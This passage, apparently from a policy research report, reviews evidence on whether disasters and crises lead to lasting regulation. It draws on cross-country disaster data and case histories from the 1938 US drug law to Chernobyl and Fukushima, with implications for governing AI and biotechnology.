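Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, offers some support for this explanation. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other causes. If people mainly fail to notice prevention, a crisis may help reformers more by drawing attention to what the government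 is doing than by changing what voters want.

### Disaster policy in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether governments improve their policies after bad years for natural hazards. It used reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan that governments adopted in 2005 to reduce losses from these hazards. Countries scored their own progress from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on each of the plan's 22 activities, in areas such as early warning, public education and emergency planning.

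Nohrstedt and colleagues subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They then tested whether countries that had suffered more from disasters in 2007–2011 improved more. They used records of 10,976 disasters between 1970 and 2011, mostly to establish what was normal for each country. They had usable data for 85 countries.

Because a flood that kills ten people is routine in some countries and a national shock in others, Nohrstedt and colleagues compared each country with its own past. They divided the average number of people affected by hazards in 2007–2011 by the country's average over a longer period, usually the three decades from 1980. A result above 1 meant that 2007–2011 had been worse than usual. Hazards affected 414,400 people in Swaziland (now Eswatini), almost 20 times as many as in Cabo Verde, but Swaziland's result was lower (0.60 compared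 with 0.94) because it had a worse history. They did the same for deaths, economic losses and the number of events, and repeated the calculations with longer and shorter histories.

No measure of disaster frequency or severity reliably predicted better policy. Most countries reported progress, with 63 improving and 17 slipping back, but those that had been through an unusually bad period generally improved slightly less than the others. Controlling for income, hazard type and starting score made no real difference.

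Chile and Japan reacted very differently to disaster losses far above their usual level. Chile had a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in 2010, and its losses for the period were 5.47 times its long-term average. Japan's were 3.40 times its average, largely because of the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, which also caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change. Both countries are rich and both had a severe disaster, so neither factor can explain the difference. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, but that would not necessarily affect its score for managing natural hazards.

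The scores are the weakest part of the study. Officials usually scored their own country's work, and no outside body checked the scores. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that countries gained nothing by exaggerating, because no money depended on the scores. They also compared the reports of the two biggest improvers, Swaziland and Chile, with published research. But each of those countries had submitted only two of the four possible reports, so its change was the difference between those two reports. A disaster could also lead officials to lower a score by showing them that they had been too generous before, which would hide a real improvement.

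The timing could also hide reforms, because Nohrstedt and colleagues took the disasters and the starting scores from the same years. If a country had a flood in 2008 and reformed in 2009, the reform could raise its starting score and make its later improvement look smaller.

The study was also too small to detect an uncommon effect. Outside the rich countries, the standard deviation of the changes was about half a point. If the 85 countries varied that much and half of them had been hit unusually hard, the two halves would have to differ by about 0.2 points on average for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. If disasters led one hard-hit country in ten to improve by a full point and had no effect on the other nine, the average difference would be only 0.1, and the study would probably not detect it. The results are therefore strong evidence against disasters usually leading to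 large reforms, but much weaker evidence against their occasionally doing so.

A disaster can also change some politicians' behaviour without changing national policy. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members of Congress were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their districts. The change lasted, but it was accompanied by a loss of votes at the next elections. It came mainly from members with safe seats, who could best withstand that loss. The bills may still fail if most politicians in competitive seats don't support them.

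### Economic crises and economic reform

Economists have argued for longer that crises cause reform. In *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), Dani Rodrik objected that this claim was almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters can credit the crisis if a country reforms and say the crisis was not yet severe enough if it doesn't. He also thought the claim partly circular, since a crisis is often just a policy failing badly, and people naturally start to discuss replacing a failed policy.

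People can misuse the war of attrition model in the same way, because they can always explain a continuing deadlock by saying that the delay has not yet done enough harm.

Allan Drazen and William Easterly tried to avoid this problem in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001) by checking whether countries in extremely bad condition later did better than countries in moderately bad condition. Extreme figures tend to move back towards normal anyway, so improvement in the worst cases was not enough. A country's inflation might fall from 2,000 percent to 200 percent without any special effect of the crisis, but we would not ordinarily expect it to end up below that of a country that started at 60 percent. If the worst cases regularly overtake the moderately bad ones, the depth of the crisis has probably made a difference.

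Drazen and Easterly found this pattern for extremely high inflation and where foreign currency cost far more on the black market than at the official rate. They did not find it for large budget deficits, heavy borrowing from abroad or shrinking economies. One possible reason is that very high inflation hurts almost everybody who uses money and gets worse by the week, while a government with a large deficit may still be able to borrow. The test does not fully answer Rodrik, though, because they inferred reform from later economic results and did not observe the policies themselves.

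Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody measured policy more directly in *Financial Reform* (2005). They scored how far 35 countries freed their financial systems from government control between 1973 and 1996, covering areas such as interest rates, state ownership of banks and cross-border flows of money. Balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts, encouraged liberalisation, while banking crises set it back. But crises did not account for most of the long-term trend. Countries that had made a first reform became more likely to make another, and countries that lagged behind their region tended to catch up.

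More recent evidence is less favourable to the crisis theory. Gokmen and colleagues found that financial crises were associated with slower structural reform. After a crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies much, while autocracies reversed liberalisation in several sectors. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats who feared losing power may have been trying to please powerful businesses. Their measures of reform covered finance, trade, agriculture and network industries such as telecommunications, so they were testing for much broader changes than an end to inflation.

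In both of these studies, reform means freer markets. Abiad and Mody record a setback when a government responds to a banking crisis by taking over banks and controlling interest rates, even though policy has changed a great deal. People who want safety rules for a technology are usually asking for more government control, so this result may encourage them more than it encourages economic liberalisers. A serious failure in a lightly regulated industry could also lead to new controls. But new controls are not necessarily good, and the autocrats in Gokmen and colleagues' study may have been protecting businesses from competition rather than protecting the public.

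### Applying the averages to technological disasters

If all we know is that a technology has caused a moderately serious accident, much lasting change in national policy is unlikely. Evidence from natural disasters supports this expectation, though Nohrstedt and colleagues looked at no more than eight years and could not detect rare successes.

An unprecedented accident could change policy more than an average flood does. Most governments already know that rivers flood, and many have an agency to deal with floods. The first serious accident with a new technology could reveal a danger that officials had not believed in, and might persuade even the least demanding veto player that existing rules were too weak. On the other hand, flood control faces little organised opposition in most places, and the firms that build levees have good reason to support it. Rules for AI developers or DNA companies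 would impose costs on firms that can lobby against those rules.

We can also learn little from data on ordinary disasters about the effect of extremely large ones. An event could enter Nohrstedt and colleagues' database by killing ten people or affecting a hundred. The study then divided each country's figures by its own history, which gave very different disasters more similar scores. Japan scored 3.27 for deaths in a period that included a tsunami that killed about 18,000 people, while Australia scored 2.94 for far fewer deaths. If public reaction depends on a disaster's absolute scale, or on its being unprecedented, these scores would not show it. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Drazen and Easterly found an effect of inflation only at the extremes.

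A crisis that affects every country at once is even harder to study. Governments adopted the Hyogo Framework in January 2005, less than a month after the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 220,000 people. They had planned the conference before the tsunami, but the disaster may have influenced what they agreed to and how seriously they took the agreement. Any such effect would be almost impossible to detect by comparing countries, because governments everywhere had seen the same disaster. A pandemic from an engineered virus would create the same difficulty. Researchers could compare the countries it hit hardest with the others, but every government would know about it.

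## Case histories of national rules written after disasters

Averages across many disasters can hide the few that change policy. Detailed histories of those few can show who acted, in what order, and with what plans. The table gives the time from each event to its main results.

| Event | Plans that already existed | Main result | Time after event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | A bill to replace the food and drug law, introduced in 1933 | A law requiring safety checks on new drugs | About 8 months |
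| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A programme for placing inspectors at plants | An inspection body run by the industry, and many new regulations | 9 months for the body, years for the regulations |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Oil spill bills, deadlocked since the 1970s | The Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | A draft rule on managing safety offshore | Drilling rules and a reorganised regulator, but no major safety law | 6 to 18 months |
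| Attacks of September 2001 | Wiretap powers that Congress had turned down in 1996 | The Patriot Act | 45 days |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Calls to remove Saddam Hussein | The invasion of Iraq | 18 months |

### The 1938 drug law

The food and drug law of 1906 let companies sell a new medicine without testing its safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly looked for violations after products had gone on sale. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Department of Agriculture, recruited a group to write a replacement for the 1906 law. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers described the five-year campaign that followed. He was a law professor who had helped with the first draft and admitted he was a biased judge.

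The bill's opponents were well placed to fight it because every congressional district had some businesses that it would affect. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and apple growers fought tighter limits on traces of lead and arsenic from their sprays. Cavers nevertheless thought that some new law had been likely all along. Manufacturers depended on consumers' goodwill, so rather than openly defeat the bill, they tried to weaken it while letting the public believe that Congress had acted.

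In the autumn of 1937, 105 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Many were children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts how a Tennessee company dissolved a useful new drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining stock. It could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. If the company had called its product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

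Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had already passed the bill, which would have let the FDA seize the elixir as dangerous, but only once it was on sale. The drafters had decided against a general licensing system in 1933, and Cavers was sure Congress would not have accepted one. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, and Representative Virgil Chapman each proposed requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress put Chapman's version into the larger bill, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938. Having a bill ready made the reform much faster, but the provision that might have saved the victims was added only after they died.

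The deaths did little to strengthen the rest of the bill. Its supporters wanted the FDA to police drug advertising, a proposal the House had rejected 190 to 70 in 1936. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left that job to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties were weaker. The apple growers won a new way to challenge regulations in court, although House and Senate negotiators softened it.

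Cavers's account casts doubt on the claim in the FDA's short official history, *Part II*, that public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. He found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Newspapers and radio had carried warnings about the elixir, so people knew of the deaths, but probably few were following the bill. Legislators and officials who had spent years on the bill did much of the work of getting it passed.

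On the six-step scale, this is the most complete success of the four histories. Ryan notes in *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* that an amended version of the law is still in force, and Ballentine credits its new-drug rules with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster before Congress strengthened them in 1962. But the law did not prevent every poisoning. In 1941, sulfathiazole tablets that had a safe formula but were contaminated through careless manufacturing killed or injured nearly 300 people. The FDA then tightened its controls on manufacturing.

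### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power already had a regulator and detailed rules by 1979, so the accident at Three Mile Island exposed failures in existing regulation. A relief valve stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

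Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the problem in time and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far more serious at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

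President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that people and organisations were as much at fault as equipment. It recommended replacing the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power. The NRC acted on other recommendations by demanding better training, clearer instruments and regular emergency drills. It also expanded a programme authorised in 1977 so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

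The Kemeny Commission also recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. INPO sends experienced staff, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the results with the companies' chief executives, but does not publish them. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that utilities accepted these inspections because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. This fits Olson's theory, since there were only a few dozen utilities and each had a lot to lose.

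The NRC judged that the changes "significantly enhanced U.S. reactor safety", but it was assessing its own work. The absence of another meltdown only weakly supports that judgement. About 100 reactors running for 45 years gives 4,500 reactor-years, and even if the risk were one meltdown per 4,500 reactor-years, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they happen often enough to show a trend. They fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the 2000s. But the NRC and INPO were making changes at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which contributed more to the decline.

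One of the new rules also gave state and local governments a way to block plants. The NRC began to require evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and in practice these plans depended on help from local governments. In 1983 Suffolk County in New York concluded that residents could not safely evacuate the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant and refused to take part, and the state's governor supported the county. Shoreham cost almost $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially.

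Much of the new system has lasted for over 40 years, but politicians can still change it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to more legislation than the larger Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Congress had been arguing since the 1970s about who should pay for spills. The House, like oil and shipping companies, generally wanted a federal law that would override stricter state laws, but senators from coastal states refused. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled at least 10 million gallons of crude oil. Three months later, three more vessels spilled oil in American waters within about a day. Overriding state law became very hard to defend, and in August 1990 both chambers passed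 the Oil Pollution Act without an opposing vote.

The Act let states keep their stricter laws, created a $1 billion fund for cleaning up spills and compensating victims, and required companies to prepare spill response plans. AI Impacts notes that it also banned some tankers from Prince William Sound, where the accident had happened, and phased in double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between a tanker's oil and the sea. Owners of existing ships had until 2015 to comply fully.

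Tankers spill less oil now. According to ITOPF, a body funded by shipowners, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s and about two in the 2010s. Most of the fall therefore came before the Act. The Act probably contributed to the later improvement, but a 1992 international rule, which the Act helped bring about, also required double hulls.

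Congress had written the law with tankers in mind. For an offshore rig, it limited a company's liability to $75 million beyond the cost of cleaning up, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) in the *Introduction* to *Policy Shock*, 11 workers died and nearly five million barrels of oil spilled, about 20 times as much as the Exxon Valdez lost.

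The agency responsible for safety on the rig also collected the government's income from offshore drilling, which gave it a reason to favour production. The Obama administration broke up the agency to separate these jobs. It also issued stricter drilling rules, including one the agency had drafted in 2009 that made companies run formal safety programmes. In July 2010 the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill to remove the liability limit, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf states, which helped repair the damage but did not make drilling safer. The government did not issue a detailed rule on controlling wells until 2016. The Trump administration loosened that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023.

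Congress did less in 2010 for reasons other than the size of the spill. One may be that it had no long-stalled bill that needed only one more concession to pass. The places that suffered most also depended on drilling for jobs, and Louisiana's leaders fought the temporary ban on deepwater drilling while oil was still reaching the state's beaches. Democrats then lost the House in November, seven months after the explosion.

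### Which groups mobilise after an event

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) helps explain such differences. He compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly by studying who testified at hearings and what they asked for.

Few citizens' groups campaign for protection against earthquakes or hurricanes, but earthquakes had a group of experts pressing for policy. Seismologists and engineers had helped to create a federal earthquake programme in 1977, and after each large earthquake they came to Congress with proposals for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group. After hurricanes, local officials and members of Congress did most of the talking, and they mainly wanted relief money.

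Oil spills bring in environmental groups, which already have members, lawyers and draft bills. A spill also strengthens their case because the harm, such as dead sea otters, is easy to see, and the company has little to say in reply. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had both organised well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the harm from that accident was invisible. Opponents treated it as proof that a catastrophe was possible, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held. Congressional testimony became more hostile to the industry, but no major new law followed, and most of the changes came from the NRC and INPO.

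Mobilisation matters because, if nobody is pressing for prevention, a government's easiest response is to pay for the damage. Birkland's evidence is limited because committee chairs choose the witnesses and may invite people who support what the chairs already want. The nuclear comparison also rests almost entirely on one American accident. But his explanation predicts the kind of policy that follows better than the amount of damage does, and reformers can act on it by organising experts before a disaster happens.

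### The Patriot Act and the Iraq War

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and opened a far larger policy window than any of these accidents. Officials used it for purposes well beyond preventing another hijacking.

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The law was long and technical, but it took only six weeks to write because much of it already existed as a list of requests from the Justice Department. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, the Clinton administration had asked for broader power to tap all the phones a suspect might use, but Congress removed that from the resulting law. The Patriot Act included a similar power for intelligence investigations.

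Some of the new powers had little to do with terrorism. One provision wrote into law the practice of searching a home and telling the owner later. In the year to September 2010, federal courts recorded 3,970 requests for such warrants and extensions. About three-quarters concerned drugs, and 37 concerned terrorism. To guard against permanent emergency powers, Congress had set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but this was not one of them. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent, much as Higgs's ratchet would predict. The other two lapsed in 2020.

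The invasion of Iraq had even less to do with the attacks, in which Iraq had played no part. In an open letter in January 1998, the Project for the New American Century, a small think tank, had urged President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein. Two signatories, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, became defence secretary and deputy defence secretary in 2001. Their faction was one of several in the administration. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and in its first eight months his administration's main initiative on Iraq was a plan to redesign economic sanctions. After the attacks, senior officials were terrified that terrorists might use biological or nuclear weapons, and the faction that had long described Iraq as a threat of this kind had a plan ready. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of such weapons.

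On one interpretation, the September 11 attacks shifted policy mainly by changing which elite faction won arguments inside the government. Public demand mattered less, because voters did not call for war with Iraq until the administration began arguing for it. If so, the policy response to a crisis may depend less on its cause than on which officials it makes look prescient.

Opinion polls support only part of this argument. Gallup found that 52 percent of Americans favoured sending ground troops to remove Saddam Hussein in February 2001, before the attacks. The figure was 74 percent in November 2001 and 53 percent in August 2002, just before the administration's main public campaign for the war. Most Americans were therefore willing to accept an invasion before that campaign began. But favouring a war in a poll is different from demanding one, and support fell by 21 points while military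 planning went ahead. Officials do not seem to have been following public opinion, though they might have stopped if it had been firmly against them. Removing Saddam also had support beyond one faction. In 1998 Congress passed, and Clinton signed, a law that made it official American policy, although the law funded Iraqi opposition groups and did not authorise an invasion.

Other responses to the same attacks fit the argument less well. The White House and Republican leaders in the House opposed making airport screeners federal employees, but travellers were frightened and the Senate voted 100 to 0 for federal screeners, and in November 2001 the opponents gave way. The White House also resisted an independent inquiry into the attacks. Relatives of the dead campaigned for one, won it in late 2002, and then pressed Congress to adopt its recommendations. In December 2004 Congress created a single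 director for the intelligence agencies, which official studies had been proposing since the 1950s.

The argument about elites is persuasive for Iraq, where the evidence was secret and the president could set the agenda. It is much weaker where voters could judge the problem for themselves or the victims had organised. The Iraq war also shows that a policy can be fully implemented without reducing the risk that justified it. The weapons it was supposed to remove did not exist, and the war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

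### Significant and cosmetic change

*Policy Shock*, edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Balleisen's slides from the project, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), list what separates significant change from cosmetic change. It helps if the government has already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. The amount of harm matters, as do recognisable villains and victims. People must also feel that the same thing could happen to them, which depends on distance and on whether they use similar technology and institutions. Someone has to tell a convincing story about what went wrong. Several crises close together can keep up the pressure and give reformers time to improve their ideas.

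The drug law and the Oil Pollution Act fit this list well. Each had a blocked reform waiting and an obvious culprit, and the spills of June 1989 kept oil in the news. Deepwater Horizon fits less well. It had enormous harm, dead workers and a company that Americans were happy to blame, yet Balleisen labelled its outcome "limited/cosmetic change?". The question mark seems fair, because separating safety from revenue collection was a real reform, even though Congress did little. With five factors and only a few cases, the list is also as easy as Kingdon's framework to fit to any result in hindsight.

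Balleisen also observed that reform often takes a decade or more, because both the causes of a crisis and the policies to prevent another are complicated. His main example was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, including the Dodd-Frank Act. The other cases support this observation. Ten years after Three Mile Island, the NRC was still reporting on actions it had not completed, and the final deadline for double hulls came 25 years after the Oil Pollution Act. Such delays give opponents time to weaken the rules when few people are watching. Balleisen suggested that governments consider permanent, independent bodies to investigate crises, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Such a body is already in place when a disaster happens, and it can check afterward whether anyone has followed its recommendations.

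### What histories leave out

Close case studies are most useful because they can establish the order of events. In Cavers's account, the safety check on new drugs was added in the months after the poisonings, but most of the bill had been developed in the years before. The deaths can therefore explain the safety check but not those earlier provisions. A comparison of 85 countries could not have shown this difference in timing.

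Histories are much less useful for estimating how often crises lead to reform. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulation follows crises and tragedies. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, the last chapter of *Policy Shock*, acknowledge that they chose cases in which some change typically followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. They mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change, and the American acid rain programme of 1990 as a reform without a crisis. The four histories here are all famous, so they have the same bias.

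## Case histories of international agreements after disasters and near misses

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress could impose new rules on shipowners, but nobody can force a powerful state to sign a treaty, so every major power can veto an international agreement. Even so, some crises have produced treaties within months.

### What has to change before rivals will sign

Two rivals may both be better off without a weapon and still be unable to give it up. Suppose each would gain 10 by giving it up but lose 50 if the other secretly kept it. Without inspections, each sees a 40 percent chance of being cheated. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain, so both refuse. Thorough inspections would cut the chance to 4 percent and the expected loss to 2, but foreign inspectors would also see bases and factories, which each side counts as a loss of 12. The total loss would be 14, which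 is still more than the gain, so both would still refuse.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, an idea developed by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A crisis can help by convincing both sides that the arms race is more dangerous than they had thought. If this raises the agreement's value to 15 for each side, they will accept the inspections. The rivals can also agree to a narrower ban on something visible from outside. That ban might be worth only 4 to each side, but both will sign it without inspections if the expected loss from cheating is only 1.

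Free riding is the usual obstacle to treaties on accidents and pollution. To overcome it, a treaty has to bring each country more benefit than burden, or put countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

Writers who compare past crises tend to name five conditions for an agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned interests and an available solution. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They add that the harm should hit all the major powers about equally, so that none can blame the others or hope to profit.

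### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made some radical ideas respectable. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

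President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. His plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned its rival's secrets and then pulled out with its bombs intact. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with disarmament. Every country with bombs, which then meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators.

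The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and never got it.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and call its failure "overdetermined". Many American officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build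 a bomb. His papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that his foreign minister added international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after the Americans criticised the proposal for lacking it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

There is less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American side, and this is a single case. But it shows that a shock can make an extreme proposal official policy without changing what either side is willing to give up.

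### The Cuban missile crisis and the treaties of the 1960s

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, the hotline, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. The agreement took effect the same day (FAS, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963). PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, notes that drafts of a hotline had existed since 1954. Wider disarmament talks had repeatedly stalled, and the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes communication as the one issue on which the two sides found common ground. A hotline cost almost nothing and revealed no secrets, so neither side had to give up security for transparency.

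A ban on nuclear tests was harder to negotiate. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, trace the idea to a Soviet disarmament plan of 1955. The talks kept failing over inspections, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused and said it would accept only a complete ban.

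In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted more, and the talks stalled again. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer but dropped his demand for a complete ban. Negotiators in Moscow then needed only ten days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which was close to what the Soviet Union had rejected 22 months earlier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017).

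The Cuban missile crisis was probably one of several reasons Khrushchev changed his mind. People had been worried about fallout for years, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* mentions that radioactive deposits turned up in American wheat and milk in 1959. The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so both sides had plenty of new data. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington.

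The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did not slow the arms race. Kennedy promised his military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests to win their support. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the problem. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

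The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to credit to the Cuban missile crisis. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) calls the test ban the treaty's precursor. But the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the UN General Assembly first formally took up the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, three years before the crisis, and China's first test in 1964 was a more direct reason to act. The superpowers also had an unusually strong common interest, because the treaty mainly restricted other countries. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The crisis had a clearer effect in Latin America, where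 five presidents called for a region free of nuclear weapons in April 1963. In 1967, governments there signed a treaty to create one.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away found radioactive material on their shoes and clothes. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden asked about it. Fallout contaminated farmland across much of Europe.

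On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One, which took effect in October, requires a country to notify others quickly of any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The other, which took effect the following February, sets out how countries can request and provide help.

After the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA supplied several things that would have taken years to create. The Soviet Union had belonged to the agency since it began work in 1957, so Western and Soviet officials already had a place to meet. Its staff included nuclear engineers and lawyers. In the years after Three Mile Island, its experts had also written guidelines on emergency help and on sharing information about accidents. The agency published these in 1984 and 1985, but they were voluntary because governments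 had not been willing to make them binding. In the summer of 1986, experts from about 60 countries met in Vienna and turned the guidelines into treaties in four weeks. That August, Soviet scientists gave the agency a surprisingly frank account of the accident, although it put too much of the blame on the operators. The agency's advisers corrected this in 1992, giving more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

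These conventions deal only with what happens after an accident. In 1989, plant operators set up a worldwide version of INPO, the American industry's inspection body. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, followed only in 1994. It sets general duties and has countries review one another's reports, but contains no penalties.

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, although it released perhaps a tenth as much radioactive material. The IAEA acted about as quickly as it had after Chernobyl. In September its members endorsed a nonbinding action plan that urged countries to check their plants against extreme natural hazards and to invite outside reviewers.

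In 2013, after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set stricter design goals for new reactors and required upgrades to old ones where feasible. The United States and other countries objected, and a conference in February 2015 adopted a declaration with no legal force instead. The accident did lead to binding law in the European Union, which adopted similar goals in a 2014 directive.

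The IAEA's existence cannot explain why Chernobyl and Fukushima had different results, since it existed both times and was stronger in 2011. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the agreements after Chernobyl to a threat that crossed borders. Fukushima's neighbours suffered much less, because the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. The measures under consideration also differed in cost. In 1986 there was no general duty to warn other countries, and creating one was cheap. By 2011 that duty existed, and the main remaining gap was old reactors that needed much more expensive upgrades. Two accidents are too few to show whether geography or expense mattered more.

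### The ozone layer

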